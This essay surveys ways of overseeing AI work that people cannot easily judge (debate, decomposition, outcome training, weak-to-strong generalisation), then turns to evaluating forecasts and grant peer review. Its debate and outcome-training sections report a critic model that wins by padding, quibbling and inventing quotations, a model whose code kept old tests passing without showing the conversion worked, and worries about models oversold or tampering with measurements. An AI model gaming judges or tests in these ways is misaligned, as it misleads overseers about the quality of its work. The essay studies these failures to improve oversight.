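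The protocol also rejects some sound arguments, because it can't accept one whose conclusion would change if the probabilities of its parts changed slightly. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how the main theorem of an earlier draft defined this condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust such delicate arguments anyway when the judgements behind them are imprecise. That seems reasonable, but the scheme is of little use where the only available arguments are delicate.

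### Debate with real judges

Much of the early evidence for debate came from tests in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the gain probably came from the debaters quoting useful evidence.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden passage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In each version, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Weaker AI models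 also judged the debates.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, people's accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). So debate helped people, but only to slightly above chance. The larger AI judges already knew most of the answers, which left less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why Gemma got so much worse.

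People who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of all judgements. Confidence therefore helps if the judge can leave the remaining cases undecided, but not if every piece of work needs a verdict.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate can also help during training, mainly by keeping the judge reliable. They repeated their maths experiment with a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's accuracy held up, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, and training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%.

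The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. With a limit of up to 150 words, it mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over wording. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution, although letting the solver reply made up for part of the loss. In a separate test, the critic readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit their judge unless something restricts them. They have not yet shown that debate training works for tasks without a checkable final answer.

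### Breaking the work into parts

Decomposition replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises *iterated amplification* as combining the answers to easier subquestions to produce a training signal for a hard one. A person splits the question, AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The developer trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and that model can then assist with harder questions. *Recursive reward modelling* applies the same idea to judging. The developer first trains assistants on small evaluation tasks, and these assistants then help people evaluate larger ones.

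Judging work in parts is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and the judge can combine verdicts on them into a verdict on the whole. To judge a summary of a long report, a judge could check each chapter's summary against that chapter. That would catch a wrong figure, but not a contradiction between chapters 3 and 17 that undermines the report's conclusion. Even a judge with a 99% chance of being right about each of 100 parts has only about a 37% chance of being right about all of them, if the mistakes are independent. If the parts share a mistake, checking more of them helps less than it seems to.

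Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may limit amplification as well as debate. An expert can justifiably trust a conclusion without being able to break the reasons into steps that a layperson could check, because the expert relies on concepts learned from long experience. The neonatal nurses who recognised infections before they could say how could not have given a judge such steps.

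### Training on outcomes

Sometimes the developer can let the AI act and reward it based on the results, without judging the work itself. In Go, for example, the judge only has to apply the rules and count the score. This scheme needs results that come in time, are safe to obtain and measure the right thing.

It is often hard to be sure of the last of these. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed but only showed that the old code worked. He also worries that a model whose reward depends on results measured much later could learn to tamper with the measurements, though this is speculation about future systems.

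A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by faulty reasoning, so a correct result may not mean that the work was good. An alternative is to reward each step. In a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues describe, a model that used feedback on its steps solved 78% of a set of competition-level problems, substantially more than with feedback on final answers alone. But the researchers needed 800,000 human labels on steps, so the method still needs judges who can tell whether a step is right. Recchia and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the approach carries over to fields such as medicine and law, where reasoning doesn't follow such clear steps.

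### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hopes the model learns the task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers can study this now by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues did so in 2023 and, as Elasky and colleagues report, showed that a weak model's supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

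For hard work, the developer would label easier tasks of the same kind and rely on the model to apply what it learned to the hard ones. That requires easier tasks with trustworthy labels and a reason to expect what the model learns to transfer. Since nobody judges the hard work itself, the scheme can apply where all the others fail, but nobody will notice if the transfer fails. On the easy tasks, a model that has learned to give whatever answer the labeller would give looks the same as one that has learned to give the right answer, because the two differ only where the labeller would be wrong.

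A developer can test whether a model trained on easy tasks also does well on harder ones by using hard tasks whose answers are known but kept out of training. If the model does well as the tasks get harder, that is some reason to trust it on even harder tasks, but the reason is weaker the further those tasks are from anything tested.

Barnes and Christiano expect that many important decisions will have no argument small or robust enough for debate to verify. They say overseers will have to trust what models have learned from their training data unless researchers find a class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot the flaws. Greenblatt's experience is a reason for caution about that trust. He expects developers to fairly quickly fix overselling that is easy to notice and measure, but doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix overselling that is hard to measure.

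## Judging a forecast before the outcome is known

A forecast is easy to oversell because nobody can measure how good it was until the event happens or the deadline passes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, Scott Alexander asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system answered 7%. It explained that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of vaccine work had failed, and that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. A judge could check those facts in an afternoon, but they support 3% or 15% about as well as 7%. Even in 2040 the answer may be unclear, because the US doesn't routinely count colds.

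### Scoring after the event

Once the answer arrives, scoring is simple. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q). The other term is zero only if p equals q, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Counting how often the forecaster was on the right side of 50% isn't proper, since someone who believes 51% can say 100% without lowering their expected score.

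Before the event, there is no outcome y to score the forecast p against. A judge could use their own estimate r in place of the true probability q, but then the forecast affects the expected score only through (p − r)², its squared distance from the judge's estimate. That score is useful only if r is better than p, and a judge with a better estimate has already done the forecaster's job.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, and Ann forecasts 10% while Bob forecasts 20%. If the event doesn't happen, Bob's Brier score is 0.04 and Ann's is 0.01, so Bob is worse by 0.03. If it does happen, Bob scores 0.64 and Ann 0.81, so Bob is better by 0.17. On average Bob is worse by 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06, six times as large. Over n independent questions,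 the standard error of the average difference is 0.06/√n, so it takes 144 questions for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

Even then, Ann has only about a 50% chance of leading by two standard errors. She would need about 290 questions for an 80% chance. In late 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) counted just 48 questions for comparing AI models with people in a series run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. With that many, Ann's expected lead would be about 1.2 standard errors.

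The 144 questions also have to be independent, and real questions rarely are. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, then n questions are equivalent to n/(1 + 0.05(n − 1)) independent ones. At that correlation, 144 questions are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and adding more questions cannot raise that figure above 20.

When many questions depend on the same event, scoring can reward bad forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of political questions about 2025 that are asked before the 2024 US election. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners. A gambler answers every question as if one candidate were certain to win, and gets an excellent score half the time and a poor one the other half. With many entrants, some gambler will have guessed right, so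 the top score probably overstates that forecaster's skill. Testing over several separate periods helps, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

Paleka and colleagues also show how common measures can mislead. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If asked whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but no use. One who gives five front-runners, including the eventual pope, 10% each and the rest about 0.5% is worse calibrated but far more useful. The useful forecast gets a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better), but an average Brier score can hide skill at predicting rare events. In a test where half the questions look like coin-flips and half concern events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who answers every rare-event question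 perfectly but says 50% on the coin-flips averages 0.125. Another who says 5% on every rare-event question but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and looks better. A judge who wants warning of disasters should therefore score the rare-event questions separately.

### What a judge can check sooner

Before the outcome is known, a judge can still check a forecast for contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 60% chance, B a 50% chance if A happens, and A and B together a 40% chance. The first two figures imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Anyone allowed to bet at the forecaster's odds could exploit the error. They would sell the forecaster a ticket that pays £1 if A and B both happen for 40p, buy one that pays £1 if B happens for 50p, refunded if A doesn't happen, and buy one that pays 50p if A happens for 30p. They would make 10p whatever happened.

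*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this idea into formal checks and gives an algorithm that adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to pass them. The checks are easy to run and need no knowledge of the subject. They can expose errors, but they can't show that a forecast is right. If the forecaster changes 40% to 30%, the contradiction is gone, and the 60% for A may still be far off.

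With enough resolved questions, a forecaster's track record reveals overconfidence and lack of skill, which credentials don't. *AIA Forecaster* says that even subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. The record covers only the kinds of question that have resolved, though, so the judge has to assume that the new question is similar.

Other methods use people's answers in place of the missing outcome. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a respondent scores higher the better their report predicts another respondent's report. If both have looked into the same question, each one's findings are a clue to the other's, so they can expect a better score by looking and reporting honestly. But people can also score well by all giving the same answer without looking.

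In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers score higher when they turn out more common than people predicted. Suppose 65% of a panel answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the geometric average of the panel's predictions was 75%. "No" has 35% support against a predicted 25%, so it scores ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34, while "yes" scores ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14. "No" beats the prediction because the people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong. The method can therefore find knowledge that only a minority has, but not knowledge that nobody has.

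Reciprocal scoring, from a 2021 paper by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, uses two groups of skilled forecasters that don't communicate with each other. Each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast and earns more for getting closer. Since the other group is also trying to be right, the best strategy is usually to estimate the truth as accurately as possible. The paper reported that people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded on outcomes. The method penalises careless and eccentric answers, including eccentric ones that turn out to be right.

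A forecaster can be confident, consistent and wrong and still pass all of these tests. Forecasts of AI progress may be an example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems with million-dollar prizes. The estimate contained no inconsistency, and the forecasters had excellent records on other subjects. They also largely agreed with each other, so peer prediction and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the estimate. If they all relied too heavily on historical rates of progress, they agreed because they made the same mistake.

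Some experts reply that there may be no problem, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and the misses on AI may be one big correlated miss that won't recur. They could be right, but this is hard to settle because the outcomes of related questions are correlated, so 144 of them may provide only as much evidence as 18 independent ones.

### AI forecasters against skilled people

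AI has made forecasts much cheaper to produce, but the outcomes still take just as long to arrive. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from superforecasters, the people with the best records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

AI forecasts are now about as good as superforecasters' on questions that resolve within months. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that uses only questions with no answer yet, and superforecasters beat every model. They were still ahead in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer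 distinguish several systems from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, it ranked above the superforecasters.

The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute adjusts for the difficulty of newer questions to compare their forecasts with those of today's AI. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round of human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the human baseline frozen, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually match the baseline by luck. Both points are sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts.

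Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having professionals and AI systems ("bots") forecast the same questions in the same season. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
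|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

These figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last two are too small to distinguish from zero, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the team of the best ten.

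In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, however. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

Parity on short-range questions seems likely, but a tie doesn't prove equal skill. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Metaculus's comparisons use around 100 questions and about ten experts. Under a logarithmic score like Metaculus's, telling Ann from Bob would take about 176 independent questions.

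### Testing on past questions

Developers often avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, or asking a model about events that have already happened but that it supposedly hasn't read about. They can then change the system and rerun the same questions. Paleka and colleagues explain how the answers can still reach the model.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answers. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026, and the tester could already know the result only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for similar reasons. They also trained a small 2021 language model to answer four-option questions from a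 third test, which a program had written from news articles. Without any documents, the model got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

Search engines can also leak later information into results limited to earlier dates. A search limited to dates before December 2018 for "wuhan", a city of millions, prominently returned its Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. A model that finds old betting odds on a question can also match the human crowd by copying them. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* tested leading systems on 400 past ForecastBench questions against a simple baseline, which was the crowd's estimate or, for questions built from data, the historical rate. Only the paper's own method beat the baseline significantly.

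Paleka and colleagues argue that without asking about events that haven't happened yet, nobody can rule out that these leaks inflated the results, though they don't claim to have shown that the leaks inflated any particular result. They suggest scoring forecasters on how much they improve on the crowd's forecast, so that copying it earns no credit.

### From months to decades

Backtests are also getting shorter, because developers now train models on more recent text and replace them sooner. Almost all the evidence about AI forecasting is therefore about forecasts a few months ahead, while many decisions depend on what will happen over decades.

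Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill holds up over longer periods. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Everyone gets worse with distance, but the better forecasters stayed ahead. The one longer-range study mentioned on Astral Codex Ten covers 25-year forecasts by people, and is probably the 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues that scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, so a judge can't assume that specialist knowledge improves 25-year forecasts on every subject.

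*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that forecasters can't practise on long-range questions, because the feedback arrives too late. Short-range practice may even teach the wrong habits, since "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for forecasting next month but may be a bad one for 2050. Some systems also have hard limits on how far ahead they can be predicted. Weather forecasts, for example, are no better than chance beyond about 15 days.

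Nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasters over years. They may also handle some kinds of short-range question less well than others. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?), the AI did significantly worse. Such questions matter for choosing between interventions. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. That would give long-range results without decades of waiting, provided that no knowledge of those events leaked through. It would still cover only a few separate stretches of history, and the same wars and inventions would affect most of the answers within each one.

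### Which oversight schemes work for forecasts

Training on outcomes suits forecasts that resolve soon. A single outcome is a noisy signal, and in the example it favours Bob over Ann one time in ten. But the noise isn't biased towards forecasts that sound convincing, so it averages out over many independent questions. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, as long as the developer uses the average score and not the model's rank in a contest. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on past events can memorise what happened, which helps it on later questions without making it a better forecaster. Training in date order avoids giving away the future but only teaches the model to predict a short way ahead.

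Ratings are a poor substitute for a known outcome. They depend on how close the forecast is to the rater's own estimate and how plausible the reasons sound, so a model trained on them learns to predict the rater's judgment. If the rater thinks colds will be hard to beat, a fluent argument for a 7% chance of success gets a good score whether the right figure is 2% or 30%.

Critiques and debate can correct factual errors in a forecast. A critic could check whether FutureSearch's system described the vaccine research correctly, or ask whether it had considered that AI might speed up medicine. The judge can look up the vaccine research, but how much AI will speed up medicine by 2040 is itself a forecast, so the debate may end without a claim the judge can verify.

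Breaking the forecast into parts has a similar problem. In the system's forecast, infections halve only if several conditions all hold. If there are four, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of halving is about 6%. At 60% each, it is about 13%. A ten-point error in each part therefore roughly doubles the total, and no one can check the parts yet either.

The remaining option for long-range questions is to train on ones that resolve soon and rely on the skill to transfer. A developer can test this by training a model on questions that resolve within a month and checking whether it still beats a simple historical rate on questions that take up to a year, though 2040 is far beyond that. The judge can also ask for forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether a broad treatment to prevent colds will reach final-stage trials by 2030. A forecaster could get all of these right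 and still be wrong about 2040, but repeated misses would be a good reason, years before the deadline, to discount the 7% forecast.

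## Judging a research proposal before the research is done

In a research proposal, the applicant predicts that the work will succeed and that the result will matter. A funder who rejects the proposal may prevent anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that researchers drop between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down. Funders therefore learn how good their choices were mainly from the proposals they accepted.

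### How a funding panel works

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, spends about half its outside grant money on project grants called R01s, which typically run for up to five years. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, describe how it chose them:

1. NIH sends the application to a committee of scientists who work in the field.
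2. Three members read it closely and give preliminary scores.
3. The committee meets to discuss roughly the better half of its applications, and every eligible member scores each of these.
4. NIH turns the average score into a percentile, the percentage of the committee's applications that scored at least as well. A low percentile is therefore good.
5. One of NIH's institutes funds applications, mostly in order of percentile, until its money runs out.

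In 2007 and 2008 the institutes funded 17.4% of 39,337 new applications. About 15% of those awards went to applications that would not have been funded based on percentile alone. The institutes also negotiated changes to many projects before funding them.

Applicants bear most of the cost of grant peer review. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people who had applied to or reviewed for four British schemes. The median applicant spent 15 days on a proposal and the median lead applicant 25. The median reviewer spent 5 hours on each proposal, and panel members spent about 33 hours preparing for a meeting. One application cost £24,445 in people's time, of which applicants bore 89%. Only 11% of those invited replied, and they estimated their own hours, but other surveys also find that applying takes a long time. Schweiger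 (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, found that a new proposal in Austrian energy research took about 50 working days, so applicants together spent about 300 days writing for each proposal funded. Some of this effort is useful anyway, since 80% of Pollitt and colleagues' applicants said writing the proposal had sharpened their thinking.

Judging a proposal takes far less time than writing one. But the funder wants to know how the research will turn out, and after five hours of reading a reviewer can only offer an opinion about that. The opinion's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the results (its predictive validity).

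### Do the scores predict anything?

Li and Agha tested this in *Big names or big ideas*, a 2015 paper that Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with notes. They counted the papers, citations and patents that followed 137,215 R01 grants NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They left out rejected applications because a grant helps a researcher publish, so comparing winners with losers would have mixed the panel's judgement with the effect of the money.

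A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 19% fewer citations. The figure hardly changed when the comparison included only grants that the same committee had judged in the same year. It fell to 15% after adjusting for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, and stayed there after also adjusting for career stage, past grants and university. The scores therefore helped predict citations beyond what the applicant's CV could.

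Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that had percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. They split the grants into a more-cited and a less-cited half and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the panels' scores gave 0.54. Grants with percentiles of 2 or better stood out, but from 3 to 20 the scores predicted little. Even among grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% (334 of 1,987) produced no citations.

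The two results describe almost the same relationship, although they sound contradictory. Citations varied widely between grants in Li and Agha's sample, with an average of 291 and a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of 291 is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08.

The AUC can be converted into a correlation too. Suppose that scores and citations follow a normal distribution together, with correlation r. Grants in the more-cited half are on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean in citations, and the others are as far below it, so the average scores of the two halves differ by 1.60r standard deviations. The difference between two random scores has a standard deviation of about √2. This gives

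AUC ≈ Φ(1.60r/√2) = Φ(1.13r)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUC of 0.54 means that r is about 0.09. Fang and colleagues also fitted a straight line, and the scores explained 0.78% of the variation, which again gives r = √0.0078 = 0.09.

With an r of 0.09, picking the best-scored of ten proposals gains 0.09 × 1.54 = 0.14 standard deviations, so the chosen proposal is on average as good as one that beats about 55% of the others. The gain looks larger in citations. Fang and colleagues' line drops by 9.6 citations for each percentile point. If ten proposals are spread evenly over the top 20 percentiles, their average percentile is about 10 and the best is at about 2, so choosing the best gains about 8 × 9.6, or 77 citations, which is more than a quarter of the average grant's total. A judge with a very low r can still be useful when the candidates differ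 this much, provided that the funder wants citations.

### Objections to the test

Lindner and Nakamura, who wrote from the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, argue that citations are not a valid measure of what research achieves. Scientists tend to cite papers that help them persuade their readers, so a striking result collects more citations than an equally relevant study that found nothing. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out not to be reproducible. So a panel that preferred careful, unexciting work would score poorly on this measure.

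They also object that the studies could observe only funded proposals, nearly all of which had good scores. Such a narrow range of scores makes any predictor look worse. When the psychologist Thorndike developed a test for choosing trainee pilots, its scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13% of applicants. The institutes also changed many weaker projects before funding them, so the citations came from projects that differed from the ones the panel had scored.

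Panels are probably better at judging the full range of applications than at distinguishing among the best ones. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.09 within the best fifth corresponds to about 0.19 over all applications, which would double the selection gain. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. But NIH's cutoff falls inside the best fifth, so panels have to choose among those applications, and the lower correlation is the relevant one for that choice.

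The objection about citations is harder to answer, because nobody has a better measure for a hundred thousand grants. Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would require funding proposals at random from the whole range of scores, and that nobody had run one.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals and not from the reviewers or the circumstances. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, list earlier studies in which the ICC for a single reviewer was between 0.17 and 0.37. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has an ICC of ρ, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

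kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.56, and it takes seven to reach 0.75, the conventional threshold for "good".

Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement was due to some reviewers consistently disagreeing with their colleagues more than others did. Most of the variation was specific to the application. The researchers therefore expect little from interventions aimed only at reviewers, and small gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

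Larger panels wouldn't help much either. If a panel's average score has a reliability of 0.56 and correlates at 0.09 with later citations, a panel large enough for random errors to cancel out would correlate at 0.09/√0.56, or about 0.12. Reliability is probably lower among the best proposals alone, so the improvement could be somewhat larger. Even so, most of what the panel can't predict seems to come from the research itself, or from mistakes that reviewers share.

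Reviewers agree more about applicants than about their proposed research. Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, studied a Canadian scheme that judged applicants first and then the research programmes of roughly the top third. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures agreement between reviewers, was 0.54 for applicants and 0.25 for programmes. Some of the difference comes from the narrower range at the second stage. Asking reviewers to rank the programmes instead of rating them takes little effort and raised the ICC for programmes to 0.38.

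*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union scheme, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. But *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) notes that discussion makes members of a panel agree more with each other and less with other panels. If two panels reach different verdicts after discussion, the agreement within each doesn't show that either is right.

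Weak proposals appear to be easier to identify than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains some of this gap, since two reviewers who reject most proposals will often reject the same one. The reviewers' subject expertise made no difference.

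Reviewers agree less about how much a fault matters. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024), 605 experienced reviewers scored short summaries of invented proposals. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.61 for a proposal with no weaknesses and about 0.27 for proposals with a risky method, a risky investigator or both. When 83 of the reviewers scored the same summaries again two weeks later, those who had the risky method gave overall scores unrelated to their first ones, though this group had only 26 reviewers.

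### Proposals that are unusually new

Reviewers may also share a dislike of certain proposals, which a larger panel would not correct. Boudreau and colleagues looked for such a shared dislike by running a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to review 15 short proposals each, chosen at random from 150. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

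Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest reviewers scored proposals 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. The researchers think experts notice more faults. That makes experts good at refuting proposals, but it also means that a proposal's score depends on who reads it.

A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower, by about as much as proposals close to the reviewer's own field did. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, so they can't rule out that very novel projects turn out worse on average. Even then, a funder may want some of them, because a few grants receive most of the citations (in Li and Agha's sample, the median was 116 and the average 291), and a project with a poor typical result can have a better chance than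 most of an exceptional one. A single score for expected quality doesn't show that chance.

Applicants adapt their proposals to what panels like. Pollitt and colleagues retell a 1948 satire by the physicist Leo Szilard about a rich man who wants to slow science down. A friend advises him to set up a foundation with committees of leading scientists. The best researchers would then be busy reading applications, and everyone else would choose safe problems that were sure to yield publishable results. An AI system trained on the committees' scores would be under even stronger pressure than people to optimise for what the committees reward.

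### Drawing lots

If panels can't rank the good proposals, they could stop ranking them. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best 20% and that the funder then choose among these at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. According to Pollitt and colleagues, the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among borderline proposals.

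A lottery of this kind saves little money. In the British schemes, reviewers and panel members together cost about £2,700 per application, not counting the funder's own running costs. With 23% of applications succeeding, that is about £11,800 per funded project, or 1.4% of the average amount requested. Suppose a funder can pay for half of the proposals in NIH's best 20 percentiles. Choosing by score instead of by lottery improves the average percentile from 10 to 5, which on Fang and colleagues' line corresponds to about 48 more citations per grant, a sixth of the average. This compares British costs with American citations, but it would have to be badly wrong for the benefit of reviewing not to justify its cost.

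So the case for lotteries depends on other arguments. If citations are a bad measure, the 48 may be worth nothing. A lottery also gives an unusual proposal the same chance as any other, provided reviewers didn't reject it in the first round. And funders no longer have to pretend that a proposal at the 12th percentile is better than one at the 15th.

Shortening the application would save more, because applicants bear most of the cost. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian scheme in which applicants took seven days on average, reviewers read each proposal for 36 minutes and the panel discussed it for ten. Pollitt and colleagues point out that a lottery reduces costs only if it starts from a similarly short outline. The Swiss lottery still requires a full application.

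### AI as researcher and reviewer

AI can save reviewers time without making reviews more accurate. La Caixa Foundation in Spain has tried using AI to predict which outline proposals reviewers would reject and remove them. Because such a system predicts reviewers' decisions rather than how the research would turn out, it repeats their mistakes.

Testing whether AI can itself judge research directions is harder, because somebody has to know which directions were good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this on a small scale, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent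 built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU set-ups, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, dropped them when the tests failed, and never went back, although they had more than half of the model budget left at the end. One agent tried six measures, found that none worked, and concluded that no such measure could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed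 that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A second run on the same question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

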